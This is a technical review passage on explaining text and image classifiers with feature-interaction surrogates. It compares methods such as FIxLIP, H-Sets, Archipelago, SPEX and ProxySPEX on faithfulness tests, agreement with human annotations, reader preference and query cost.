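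The features are the words or word pieces of the caption and the patches of the image. FIxLIP sets hidden patches to zero after normalising the image, which makes them roughly grey, and makes the text encoder ignore hidden words. It keeps each feature with probability *p* and fits a second-order surrogate by least squares. The resulting coefficients are weighted Banzhaf scores. At *p* = 0.5 they are the same as Faith-Banzhaf, while a higher *p* gives more importance to lightly masked inputs. Readers who want a single score per feature can convert them:

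$$a_i = b_i + p \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}$$

where *b* denotes the coefficients of the second-order surrogate. This is the earlier rule that each feature absorbs half of its pair coefficients, with *p* in place of one half.

CLIP encodes images and captions separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions produce a million similarity scores from 2,000 encodings. Baniecki and colleagues used about 2 million scores per explanation, far more than the 43,000 queries SPEX needed for the longest reviews. Sampling error should therefore be small in the main comparison, which used a version of CLIP with 49 patches per image.

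The deletion and insertion tests used 1,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO. For each number of visible features, a greedy search looked for the sets with the highest and lowest predicted similarity. FIxLIP did better than GAME and Grad-ECLIP, two first-order methods that use the model's attention or derivatives. The result also held for SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type. *p* = 0.7 worked better when the test hid up to half of the input, and *p* = 0.3 when it hid more, as the algebra would suggest.

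One photograph of a man and a child in a restaurant shows why a single weight per feature is not enough. FIxLIP hid their faces but kept the words "man" and "child" in the caption, and CLIP rated the image and caption as less similar than when everything was hidden. A first-order method left the word "restaurant" visible, and the similarity stayed near that of the fully hidden input. A word raises the similarity when the visible patches show what it names and can lower it when they do not.

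XCLIP, another second-order method, did badly on the deletion and insertion tests even though it scores pairs of features. It scores only pairs of one word and one patch, and Baniecki and colleagues attribute its poor results to the lack of single-feature terms and of pairs within the image or within the caption.

XCLIP did much better on a version of the "pointing game". Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. Each object's name should interact positively with the patches that show the object and negatively with the rest. The score is the share of total interaction strength with the expected sign, averaged over 500 inputs.

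| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values (first-order) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (pairs) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, *p* = 0.5 (pairs) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The scores of first-order methods fall towards the random score of 0.25 as the caption names more objects. This was almost certain to happen, because a single weight per patch cannot show which word the patch belongs to. The test shows that pair scores can convey useful information that first-order scores cannot, but not that they describe CLIP more accurately. It also assumes that CLIP matches words to objects correctly, so an accurate explanation would score badly if CLIP matched them wrongly.

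FIxLIP became less faithful for a version of CLIP with 196 patches. The patches and a 30-token caption form 25,425 pairs, too many to fit easily. By default, FIxLIP ranks the features with a first-order method and then fits pairs only among the top 72. This could remove the features that most need pair terms, since redundant features may have small first-order weights.

### Sets of pixels in image classifiers

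*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions among individual pixels instead of superpixels or patches. The method first divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects. Within a region, it picks the pixel that Integrated Gradients ranks highest, then uses the Hessian, the table of the classifier's second derivatives, to find other pixels that interact with it. Each entry measures how much the effect of changing one pixel depends on the value of another, so it is the counterpart of the second difference for very small changes.

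H-Sets adds pixels whose entries exceed a threshold to the set, then continues searching from the strongest of them until the set reaches a limit of 2,000 features for ImageNet or 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Because the threshold is positive, the search leaves out pairs with large negative entries, even though those pixels interact too. H-Sets normally builds five sets per image.

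To score a set, H-Sets gradually changes the image from a blank one to the original and adds up how strongly the output responds to the set's pixels along the way. It repeats this for random subsets and sums the results. Unlike a Möbius coefficient, the sum has no alternating signs, so pixels that matter only separately can also give a set a high score. H-Sets then merges the sets into a single importance map. The removal test therefore evaluates a ranking of pixels, as it would for a first-order method, and uses no pair terms to choose what to hide.

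Mehrotra and colleagues were concerned that ordinary deletion creates artefacts, so they used ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. The score is the average fall in the classifier's output as the test removes more of the top-ranked pixels. They tested four classifiers on each dataset, using 1,000 correctly classified images.

The table also includes DeepLift, which compares the network's activity on the input image with its activity on a reference image. CAFO uses first derivatives to look for the change to the image that would most increase the classifier's error, and CASO adds second derivatives. Archipelago scores groups of superpixels by showing the classifier each group alone, and MoXI adds patches one at a time, choosing whichever raises the output most.

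| Classifier | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | CAFO | CASO | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
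| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beats the other interaction methods in every comparison, but it does not always beat first-order methods. DeepLift, whose results appear only in the supplement to *H-Sets*, scores clearly higher than H-Sets for VGG and DenseNet on ImageNet. Averaged over the four ImageNet classifiers, DeepLift scores 0.36 and H-Sets 0.34. On CUB, Integrated Gradients beats all the interaction methods except H-Sets on three of the four classifiers, and H-Sets leads it by only 0.02 to 0.05.

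CAFO and CASO give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the second-order term. Their scores are the same to two decimal places for all eight classifiers, so adding interactions this way made no measurable difference to which pixels mattered most.

It is also unclear how much of H-Sets' success comes from the Hessian. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the starting pixels from Integrated Gradients with random ones, the CUB scores for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, well below Integrated Gradients alone. This means much of H-Sets' performance there came from a first-order method. On ImageNet, however, H-Sets with random starting pixels still beat Integrated Gradients for VGG and MobileNet. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected the score for MobileNet on ImageNet, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.41. A useful control would grow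 the sets from the same starting pixels without the Hessian, for example by adding their nearest neighbours.

Mehrotra and colleagues checked that the object outlines don't force H-Sets to highlight whole objects. They trained a digit classifier on images where an irrelevant patch revealed the label, and H-Sets correctly highlighted the patch instead of the digit.

A second test replaced random sets of pixels and measured the correlation between their average importance and the change in output. H-Sets' correlations were between 0.01 and 0.25, and seven of the eight were below 0.13. Mehrotra and colleagues report that H-Sets consistently does best on this test, but CAFO and Archipelago both score higher for DenseNet on CUB (0.14 and 0.11, compared with 0.03 for H-Sets). An importance map can therefore rank features well enough to do well in a removal test and still be almost useless for predicting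 how the output changes when random pixels are replaced.

These results are only indirect evidence about LIME. None of the first-order methods fits a linear surrogate to masked images, and all of them score pixels instead of superpixels. LIME might do better or worse than Integrated Gradients in the same test, depending partly on how well the superpixels match the parts of the image that the classifier uses.

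H-Sets is also slow, taking between 16 and 46 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 seconds for Integrated Gradients. CASO took between 1.3 and 16 seconds, while CAFO produced equally good rankings in less than 0.2 seconds.

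## Agreement with human annotations and readers' preferences

Removal tests compare an explanation with the classifier's behavior, while other tests compare it with human judgments, either annotators' labels for phrases, sentences and image regions or readers' choices between two displays. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable) from faithfulness and from utility (whether it helps them reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision). Agreement with annotations is evidence of plausibility, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier reaches its outputs the way people do, and readers often want to find out whether it does.

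### How Archipelago builds and scores groups

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, began by criticizing pair scores. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", Shapley-Taylor gives the pair "bad" and "awful" a positive score. This is correct as a second difference, but it looks wrong on a display where positive scores indicate praise.

Their method, Archipelago, first groups features and then scores each group differently. To find the groups, it computes each pair's second difference twice, once with all other features visible and once with all hidden, and averages the two squares. Squaring stops second differences of opposite sign from cancelling, so Archipelago detects the pairs in the majority rule, which a plain average misses.

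Archipelago can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are visible and some are hidden. Tsang and colleagues consider these unlikely because a placeholder has no meaning for the remaining words to interact with. As a check, they added random masks to the two fixed ones, and the list of strongest pairs soon stopped changing much. They also tested the detector on four artificial functions of 40 features, where it ranked the interacting pairs perfectly. Most other detectors were close to chance on three of the four. However, those three functions contain AND rules with 20 features, which random masks almost never satisfy and Archipelago's fixed masks suit well.

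The next step joins overlapping pairs. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" with "bland", the three words become one group. As with Mahé's groups, this doesn't prove a three-way interaction. The score of a group *S* is then

$$\varphi(S) = v(S) - v(\text{none})$$

which is the output with only that group visible minus the output with everything hidden. It equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all non-empty groups inside *S*, including single features, so it is a total effect rather than an interaction. The earlier pair of negative words with a second difference of +1, which together lowered the score by 3, would get an Archipelago score of −3.

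### Comparing the scores with labels

For text, Tsang and colleagues used BERT and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated phrases and whole sentences on a five-point scale. They correlated each method's scores with these ratings, separately for single words and for phrases.

For images, they used ResNet152 and the object outlines in MS COCO. Each outlined region counted as correct if it belonged to the class the network ranked first. The image score is the probability that a correct region ranks above an incorrect one, so a random ranking would score 0.5. All three columns below use only the highest and lowest 10 per cent of each method's scores.

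| Method | Words, correlation | Phrases, correlation | Image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (hide the group, keep the rest) | 0.333 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Integrated Gradients (first-order) | 0.473 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 | – |
| Mahé | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.712 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.160 | −0.018 | 0.530 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.657 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Sampling Contextual Decomposition (text only) | 0.622 | 0.742 | – |
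| Sampling Occlusion (text only) | 0.670 | 0.794 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.919 |

Archipelago has the best result in every column, but the table does not show that interaction terms generally improve agreement with people. Integrated Gradients, a first-order method, beats Mahé and all three scores based on second differences or second derivatives on phrases and, where results exist, on images. LIME is not in the comparison. The Shapley-based pair methods score low on phrases mainly because synergy and redundancy are not the same as praise and criticism.

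The comparison between Archipelago and Difference is more informative. Both measure the effect of a whole group, but Archipelago shows the classifier the group alone, while Difference hides the group from the full input. In the earlier "not bad" example, "bad" scores −2 when shown alone, but hiding it from the phrase lowers the output by 1.5, so Difference gives it +1.5. Someone asked to rate the word "bad" would rate it negatively, as Archipelago does. Both scores are exact measurements of the same classifier, but +1.5 is more useful to a reader who wants to know what "bad" contributed to this prediction.

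The test also favours methods that show the classifier a phrase alone, because BERT was trained on the same dataset. BERT's output for a short phrase should resemble the human rating of that phrase, so a high correlation may partly reflect the classifier's accuracy.

The results for single words don't involve interactions, since Archipelago's score for a word is the output with only that word visible minus the output with none visible. For a single word, Shapley-Taylor gives either this score or the Shapley value, depending on whether the explanation includes pairs. Its result of 0.657 should therefore match either Archipelago's 0.745 or the 0.160 in the Shapley interaction row, but it matches neither. Sampling error or a difference in the code may explain the discrepancy.

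Tsang and colleagues tested each method only on the phrases to which it gave extreme scores, so each method's own scores determined its test set. They report similar results when they keep a larger share of the phrases.

### When disagreement is informative

Tsang and colleagues want explanations to fit people's prior beliefs so that users do not reject a model that works. Trusting a model that doesn't work is at least as serious a mistake. When they explained a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the highlighted groups repeatedly covered the large blood vessels near the heart. If radiologists had outlined the lungs as the correct region, the explanation would have scored badly, even though it might have been accurate about the classifier. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier would also have failed such a test, because it showed that the classifier relied on words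 from message headers.

Mahé's explanation of a photograph of a water buffalo raises the same problem, because it shows no interaction between the animal and the water. Tsang and colleagues suggest that the water may not help the classifier, since its training photographs show water buffalo both in and out of water. They recommend checking how well a surrogate predicts the classifier's output before trusting or rejecting an explanation like this.

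### Sentences needed to answer a question

HotpotQA provides a more specific human standard, because annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues tested whether the strongest interactions found by SPEX, their search for large Fourier terms, consisted of these sentences. For each of the ten strongest groups, they calculated the share of its sentences that annotators had marked, then averaged the ten shares:

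$$\text{Recovery@}10 = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{|S^* \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

where *S*\* is the set of marked sentences and *S*ᵢ is the *i*th strongest group. The comparison methods were Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with terms up to triples, since no question needs more than three sentences. SPEX had the highest recovery for every number of masks tested. It came close to its best result with few masks, while the other two needed many more to approach it.

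A perfect score is impossible on this measure. Three marked sentences form only seven non-empty groups, so at least three of the top ten must include an unmarked sentence. If no group has more than three sentences, the maximum is 0.9, or 0.77 when only two sentences are marked. The measure also doesn't require the list to cover all the evidence, so a list that never includes one of the three marked sentences can still score 0.77.

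SPEX's groups match the annotations better than those of two other interaction methods in this test. This could be because SPEX searches for a few large terms, because it uses parity coding, or both. The test has no first-order baseline, so it cannot show whether LIME would have found the same sentences.

In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. A text of that length has 341,376 possible triples, so the match is very unlikely to be luck. But this is a single example that Kang and colleagues chose to display, and the other two methods could not run on a text that long.

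The annotators marked the sentences a person would need to answer the question. A language model might instead answer from memory or from a hint in a single sentence, and an accurate explanation would then disagree with the annotators. Kang and colleagues also measured R squared on HotpotQA, and on the shortest texts SPEX's surrogate explained 87 per cent of the variance in the model's output. This is separate evidence that the surrogate's terms describe the model, which makes the agreement with the annotators more convincing.

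### Single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared first-order and pair explanations on human agreement and removal. They used BERT and BART models on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence. Each pair explanation linked a word in one text to a word in the other. A third type linked phrases, which an algorithm formed by grouping words with strong pair scores. Because one pair of phrases contains more words than one single-word explanation, they gave every type the same number of distinct words in each test.

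Both kinds of pair explanation agreed better than single-word scores with the words people had marked. Phrase pairs agreed best with people on which parts of the two texts belonged together, and they best preserved the prediction when the model saw only the selected words. But single-word scores were better at finding words whose removal changed the prediction. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between plausibility and the removal measure, especially for phrase pairs. It is direct evidence that the explanation people agree with most need not do best on every test of faithfulness.

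They also tested whether explanations help predict the model's answers, using a second language model in place of human readers. They trained the second model to imitate the first, with and without explanations added to the text, and phrase pairs helped most. Earlier research had found that such results correlate with human judgements of usefulness. But a trained network can learn to use a format that would confuse a person, so this is only indirect evidence about readers.

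### Which explanation crowd workers preferred

In the Mahé study, Tsang and colleagues asked 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between two explanations of a sentiment classifier. One was a standard LIME bar chart with a bar for each word. The other was the same chart, but with the words of the strongest interaction combined into one bar. For "The movie makes absolutely no sense", the second chart had a single bar for "absolutely" and "no". That bar included the words' separate weights as well as their interaction, which kept the two displays similar.

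Five workers judged each of 40 sentences, and no worker judged more than four. The majority preferred the interaction explanation for 26 of the 40 sentences (65 per cent). Tsang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, which matches a one-sided test with a normal approximation. An exact two-sided test gives about 0.08, so the evidence that readers have any preference is weaker than the published p-value suggests. The result is compatible with a true share from about 50 to 78 per cent.

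Majority votes may also overstate how often individual workers preferred the interaction explanation. If each worker had a 58 per cent chance of choosing it, it would win about 65 per cent of five-person votes.

The sentences were not typical either. Each had 5 to 12 words, and the classifier had labelled them all correctly. Most importantly, the interaction's score had to have the opposite sign from LIME's weights for the same words. This gave workers a visible difference to judge, but it left out sentences where the two explanations looked much the same. We therefore can't infer from the 65 per cent how often readers would prefer the interaction explanation for an ordinary sentence.

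The test included only correct classifications, which made the workers' task easier because an explanation that matches the sentence's obvious meaning is then more likely to be right. This also excluded the cases where explanations are most useful for finding faults. The workers did not have to predict how removing a word would affect the classifier, so the study measured which explanations they preferred, not whether they understood the classifier.

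### Can people read the extra terms?

An explanation nobody can read is of little use, however accurate it is. This is a good reason to test explanations on people, but not to rely on agreement with annotations, which measures neither faithfulness nor readability. Archipelago's correlation with phrase labels, for example, would be the same whether a display showed three groups or three hundred.

Length is a practical problem for SPEX, whose surrogates averaged 36 to 370 terms, depending on the dataset and text length. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow and that text and images need different displays. The terms are also parities, which are harder to interpret than a condition such as "both words are present". Converting them to AND rules is straightforward, but a single parity of five words becomes 31 rules and a constant.

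No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether people understand displays of feature pairs or triples for text or image classifiers, or predict a classifier's output better with them, although a brief search could easily miss one. The closest studies use tabular data. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that adds one feature at a time. For a model of bicycle rentals, the tool first plots the prediction by hour, then redraws the curve for weekends, then for weekends in winter. It hides older curves to avoid clutter and colours the change made by the latest feature. In a study with machine-learning experts, the tool was helpful overall, but the experts had the most difficulty with the optional view that separates an interaction from a feature's own effect.

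*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) avoids separate interaction terms by giving a feature different curves under different conditions. After reading instructions, 25 people, from novices to experts, answered five warm-up questions each, and 83.2 per cent of their answers were correct. They had to choose the right curve, read off a feature's contribution and estimate how a change would affect the prediction. This shows that people can learn to read effects that depend on other features, at least for a simple artificial model.

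A text explanation could use the same format, listing the effect of "bad" as −2 without "not" and +1.5 with it, instead of giving "bad" a weight and adding a pair term. A fair test would show some readers this version, others the pair term, and others LIME's single weight, then ask them all to predict the classifier's output for new masks.

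## What the extra terms cost in classifier queries

For an input with 50 features, a linear surrogate has 51 coefficients, one per feature plus a constant. A second-order surrogate adds 1,225 pairs, for a total of 1,276, and a third-order surrogate adds 19,600 triples, for a total of 20,876. Plain least squares needs at least as many masks as coefficients to give a unique answer, and each mask requires one query. LIME's default of 1,000 masks for an image is more than enough for the linear surrogate but too few for all the pairs, and its default of 5,000 for a text is too few for all the triples.

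Queries can be slow. When Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads in a language model, each query scored the model on 120 questions and took about 1.7 seconds on a data-centre chip, so their 5,000 queries took about two and a half hours. At that rate, the 43,008 queries that SPEX used for the longest reviews would take about 20 hours.

### Why a larger surrogate can predict worse

A surrogate's predictions on fresh masks contain systematic error from the terms it lacks and sampling noise from estimating its coefficients on a limited set of masks. More queries can reduce the sampling noise but not the systematic error. Adding pairwise terms reduces the systematic error but increases the sampling noise.

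The estimated coefficients have sampling noise even if the classifier always gives the same output for the same mask, because the omitted terms act as noise. The parity of a triple is uncorrelated with the parity of a pair over all masks, but in a sample of 1,000 masks the two are slightly correlated by chance, so the regression attributes a little of the triple's effect to the pair. This error affects every coefficient, and a pairwise surrogate has many more coefficients than a linear one.

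For ordinary least squares with *m* random masks and *q* coefficients, the expected score on fresh masks is roughly

$$R^2 \approx 1 - U\,\frac{m}{m-q}$$

where *U* is the share of the variance that the surrogate's terms cannot explain. On film reviews of 32–63 words, the linear surrogate left about 33 per cent of the variance unexplained and the pairwise one about 10 per cent. Applying these figures to a text of 50 words gives the following estimates:

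| Masks for fitting | Linear surrogate | Pairwise surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.63 | no unique fit |
| 1,500 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1,800 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2,500 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The pairwise surrogate begins to outperform the linear one at about 1,800 masks, or 1.4 per coefficient. It needs many more when pairs explain little. If they reduced the unexplained share only from 33 to 30 per cent, it would need about 13,500.

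Ma and colleagues' experiment on language-model components is roughly in line with this, since pairs helped consistently only from about 1.6 masks per coefficient.

Ridge regression and the Lasso soften the trade-off by penalizing large coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, which reduces the noise but adds some systematic error. The Lasso can even work with more candidate terms than masks, provided that only a few of the terms matter.

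### SPEX at three sample sizes

Kang and colleagues ran SPEX and competing methods with three numbers of queries, corresponding to blocks of 16, 64 and 256 masks. The largest number of queries is 16 times the smallest. The last two columns of the table give the number of coefficients in complete surrogates for the longest input in each row.

| Features | Small | Medium | Large | Coefficients with pairs | Coefficients with triples |
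|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 | 667 | 7,807 |
| 37–92 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 | 4,279 | 129,859 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 | about 2 million | about 1.3 billion |

At the smallest setting, third- and fourth-order surrogates often lacked the data for a good fit. Even for 15 features, a fourth-order surrogate has 1,941 coefficients, more than the 1,344 masks available.

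SPEX's query count grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so an input of 1,992 words needs twice as many queries as one of 12. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX often predicted better than linear and second-order surrogates even at the smallest setting. However, its search also works less well when queries are scarce. Three blocks of 16 masks produce only 48 sums, so several large coefficients are likely to fall into the same sum, and SPEX may be unable to separate them.

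### How ProxySPEX finds interactions with fewer queries

ProxySPEX, a later method by Butler and colleagues, first queries the model once on each of a set of uniformly random masks. It then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask. Each tree splits the masks by whether one feature is visible, splits each group again by another feature, and assigns a number to each final group, or leaf. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors.

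ProxySPEX tries between 500 and 5,000 trees with several depths and learning rates, and selects among these settings by five-fold cross-validation. This fits the trees on four fifths of the masks, tests them on the remaining fifth, and repeats the process for each fifth. The search adds computing time but no classifier queries.

The method then converts the trees into Fourier terms. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' expansions gives the terms without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it.

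In the toy review, suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" hidden, the outputs are +1 and −2, so the branch expands to −0.5 − 1.5*x*, where *x* is the code for "fails". With "never" shown, the outputs are −1 and +3, so the branch expands to 1 + 2*x*. Half the sum of the two expansions is 0.25 + 0.25*x*, which gives a coefficient of 0.25 for "fails". Half their difference, shown minus hidden, is 0.75 + 1.75*x*, which gives 0.75 for "never" and 1.75 for the pair. These coefficients match the earlier expansion.

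A tree of depth five can contain up to 1,024 Fourier terms, and there may be thousands of trees. ProxySPEX adds up the terms from all the trees and keeps only the largest. On reviews and captioned images, about 200 terms predicted as well as the full set. ProxySPEX can then refit the remaining coefficients to the original queries, and it uses the result only if it lowers the cross-validation error.

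### Why trees suit these models

Trees are good at finding an interaction when its features also have effects in smaller groups. The first split picks up a single feature's effect, and later splits within a branch pick up effects that depend on that feature. Butler and colleagues' models fit this pattern, since removing one feature from a group on their list of the most important groups usually left another group on the list.

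Two other measures support the same conclusion. The first is the share of listed groups that one can build up a feature at a time with every intermediate group also on the list, and it was close to 100 per cent. The second is the share of listed groups whose subsets are all on the list. It fell somewhat as the list grew longer but remained high.

These measurements cover DistilBERT on reviews and CLIP on captioned images, but not the language models that answered questions. The evidence for those models is indirect. ProxySPEX predicts their outputs well, which would be harder if smaller subsets of the interacting inputs had no effects of their own.

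The method can fail on an exclusive-or of two features. Splitting on either feature alone gives two halves with the same average output, so the first split does not reduce the error and the training algorithm tends not to make it. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an artificial function of ten groups of five features and no smaller terms, on which boosted trees did poorly. On another function that included all the smaller subsets, the trees clearly beat the Lasso, random forests and small neural networks.

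### ProxySPEX against a sparse linear fit

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX, SPEX and a linear surrogate fitted with the Lasso. For an input with *n* features, they used 2, 4, 6 or 8 times *n* log₂ *n* queries. They call this rule a heuristic. It is adapted from the theory of recovering a few large terms from many candidates, where the number of measurements grows with the number of large terms and the logarithm of the number of candidates. The ranges in the table run from the shortest input to the longest.

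| Inputs | Features | Queries at 2 times | Queries at 8 times | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DROP | 256–512 | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 | 32,640–130,816 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 | 2,016–8,128 |
| Captioned images | 60–85 | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 | 1,770–3,570 |

The test used 20 reviews and 50 inputs from each of the other datasets, with 1,000 test masks per input. ProxySPEX predicted better than the linear surrogate even when queries were limited, and its lead grew as the linear fit levelled off.

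SPEX was competitive with the linear surrogate only towards the upper end of the range. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' good results at their smallest setting. Part of the difference may be that their tests included texts of as few as eight words, for which even the smallest setting covers many of the possible masks. On long DROP passages, SPEX had led LIME by only 0.05 with its full number of queries, so a small drop in its score could erase that lead.

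The comparison doesn't include a surrogate model with a term for every pair of features. Butler and colleagues left out methods that list every interaction because of the computation required, but a captioned image has at most 3,570 pairs. Fitting a Lasso to those pairs would have shown whether ProxySPEX benefits from its trees or simply from having interaction terms.

ProxySPEX used a tenth as many queries as SPEX, but it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the larger CLIP model, because training its trees also takes time. The speedup should be closer to tenfold for models that take longer to run.

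### Estimating interaction scores from trees

ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, also fits boosted trees to masked outputs, but uses them to estimate interaction scores such as the Shapley interaction index. It calculates the trees' exact scores directly from their leaves instead of extracting Fourier terms.

On nine tabular datasets, this calculation was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier route. It speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't reduce the number of queries. When Thies and colleagues assumed that each query took up to 100 milliseconds, ProxySHAP's advantage over ProxySPEX in total time shrank.

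ProxySHAP saves queries by estimating scores more accurately from the same number of queries. Thies and colleagues measured the squared error of the scores relative to the squared true scores, using 30 inputs from each of 54 datasets. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error with both few and many queries, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, could be more accurate for pairs of features when inputs had about 30 features and it could use many queries.

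Part of the advantage over ProxySPEX comes from not pruning. In this comparison, ProxySPEX kept only the largest terms, which together held 95 per cent of the sum of squared Fourier coefficients. Dropping small terms hardly affects predictions, but a Shapley interaction score adds up coefficients from many larger groups, so the omissions can accumulate. Thies and colleagues also gave ProxySPEX fixed tree settings instead of its usual search, which isolates the difference in extraction but may understate how well ProxySPEX can do.

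The largest inputs had 1,776 features, but they were tabular, and the models being explained were themselves boosted trees. Trees are likely to imitate such models well, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge. For text and image classifiers, calculating the true scores requires running the classifier on every mask, so those accuracy tests used at most 25 features.

Trees never match the classifier perfectly, so ProxySHAP can estimate the interaction scores of the trees' errors and add them to the trees' scores. This correction removes the trees' bias but adds sampling noise. For Shapley interactions of up to *k* features on an input with *n* features, the bound on the variance of this noise grows in proportion to *n*^(*k*−1) divided by the number of masks. With the same number of masks, moving from pairs to triples on a 50-feature input therefore multiplies the bound by 50.

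The correction improved Shapley pair scores on tables with up to 90 features when there were enough queries. It made scores for triples worse above 30 features, even with many queries. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

Tests on CLIP are more relevant to text and images. On 200 captioned photographs, with 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, ProxySHAP's pair scores did better in insertion and deletion tests than those from ProxySPEX or FIxLIP's original regression. The correction made the calculation take about ten times as long and did not improve the scores.

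ProxySHAP also had a higher R squared than the original regression when few classifier calls were available. These values are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the formula divides the squared error by the squared outputs instead of by their variance. As a result, always predicting the average output can score well above zero.

### Faster arithmetic on a complete set of outputs

*TT-FSI* presents a method that reduces only the arithmetic. The method calculates exact Faith-Shap scores but needs the model's output for every possible mask. Because the weights in the Faith-Shap formula depend only on the sizes of the groups, it can process one feature at a time while keeping two running counts, instead of building a table with a row and a column for every mask.

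The next table gives the times to compute scores up to triples. SHAP-IQ is an existing program, run in its exact mode, and the last column gives times for a simpler program that uses efficient array operations. A dash means the paper gives no time.

| Features | Outputs needed | TT-FSI | SHAP-IQ | Simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.8 ms | 2.5 ms | – |
| 14 | 16,384 | 25 ms | 2.0 s | 8.4 ms |
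| 16 | 65,536 | 156 ms | out of memory | 38 ms |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8.0 s | out of memory | – |

With 14 features, TT-FSI used 21 megabytes of memory and SHAP-IQ used 4.1 gigabytes. But the simpler program was three to four times as fast as TT-FSI on an ordinary processor, so much of the reported speed-up is due to the older programs' inefficiency. TT-FSI has a clearer advantage on a graphics processor with reduced numerical precision, where it took 41 milliseconds for 20 features and the simpler program took 158 milliseconds.

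All six test datasets were tabular, and generating the million outputs for 20 features took about 2.5 seconds. A text model that takes 10 milliseconds per query would need almost three hours to generate as many. For a 31-word review, the method would need more than two billion outputs.

*TT-FSI* also compares its exact scores with estimates from 10,000 samples and reports sizeable errors in the estimates. However, an input with 10 features has only 1,024 masks, and one with 12 has 4,096. Querying every mask would have taken fewer queries than sampling at those sizes, so the comparison is weak evidence about cases where queries are scarce. For text and images, exact methods are most useful on inputs with few features, where researchers can use them to check an estimator's scores.

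### Deciding whether to keep the pairs

Whether pairs are worth including depends on the input, the classifier and the number of queries, so it is best to test them on each explanation:

1. Draw random masks from the neighbourhood that matters to the reader, drop any repeats and query the classifier once on each.
2. Set aside a random fifth of the masks for testing.
3. Fit a linear and a pairwise surrogate to the other masks. Use the same mask weights, coding and type of penalty for both, and choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation within these masks.
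4. For each test mask, subtract the pairwise surrogate's squared error from the linear surrogate's. The average difference is the gain from pairs.
5. Divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of test masks. This gives the standard error. Keep the pairs only if the gain is more than twice as large.

Suppose the gain is 0.05 of the output's variance (a rise of 0.05 in R squared) and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the same scale. The standard error is 0.019 with 1,000 test masks, so the pairs pass, but it rises to 0.06 with only 100 masks, and they fail. The two surrogates often make large errors on the same masks, so comparing two separate R squared values, each with its own margin of error, would miss many real gains that taking differences mask by mask can detect.

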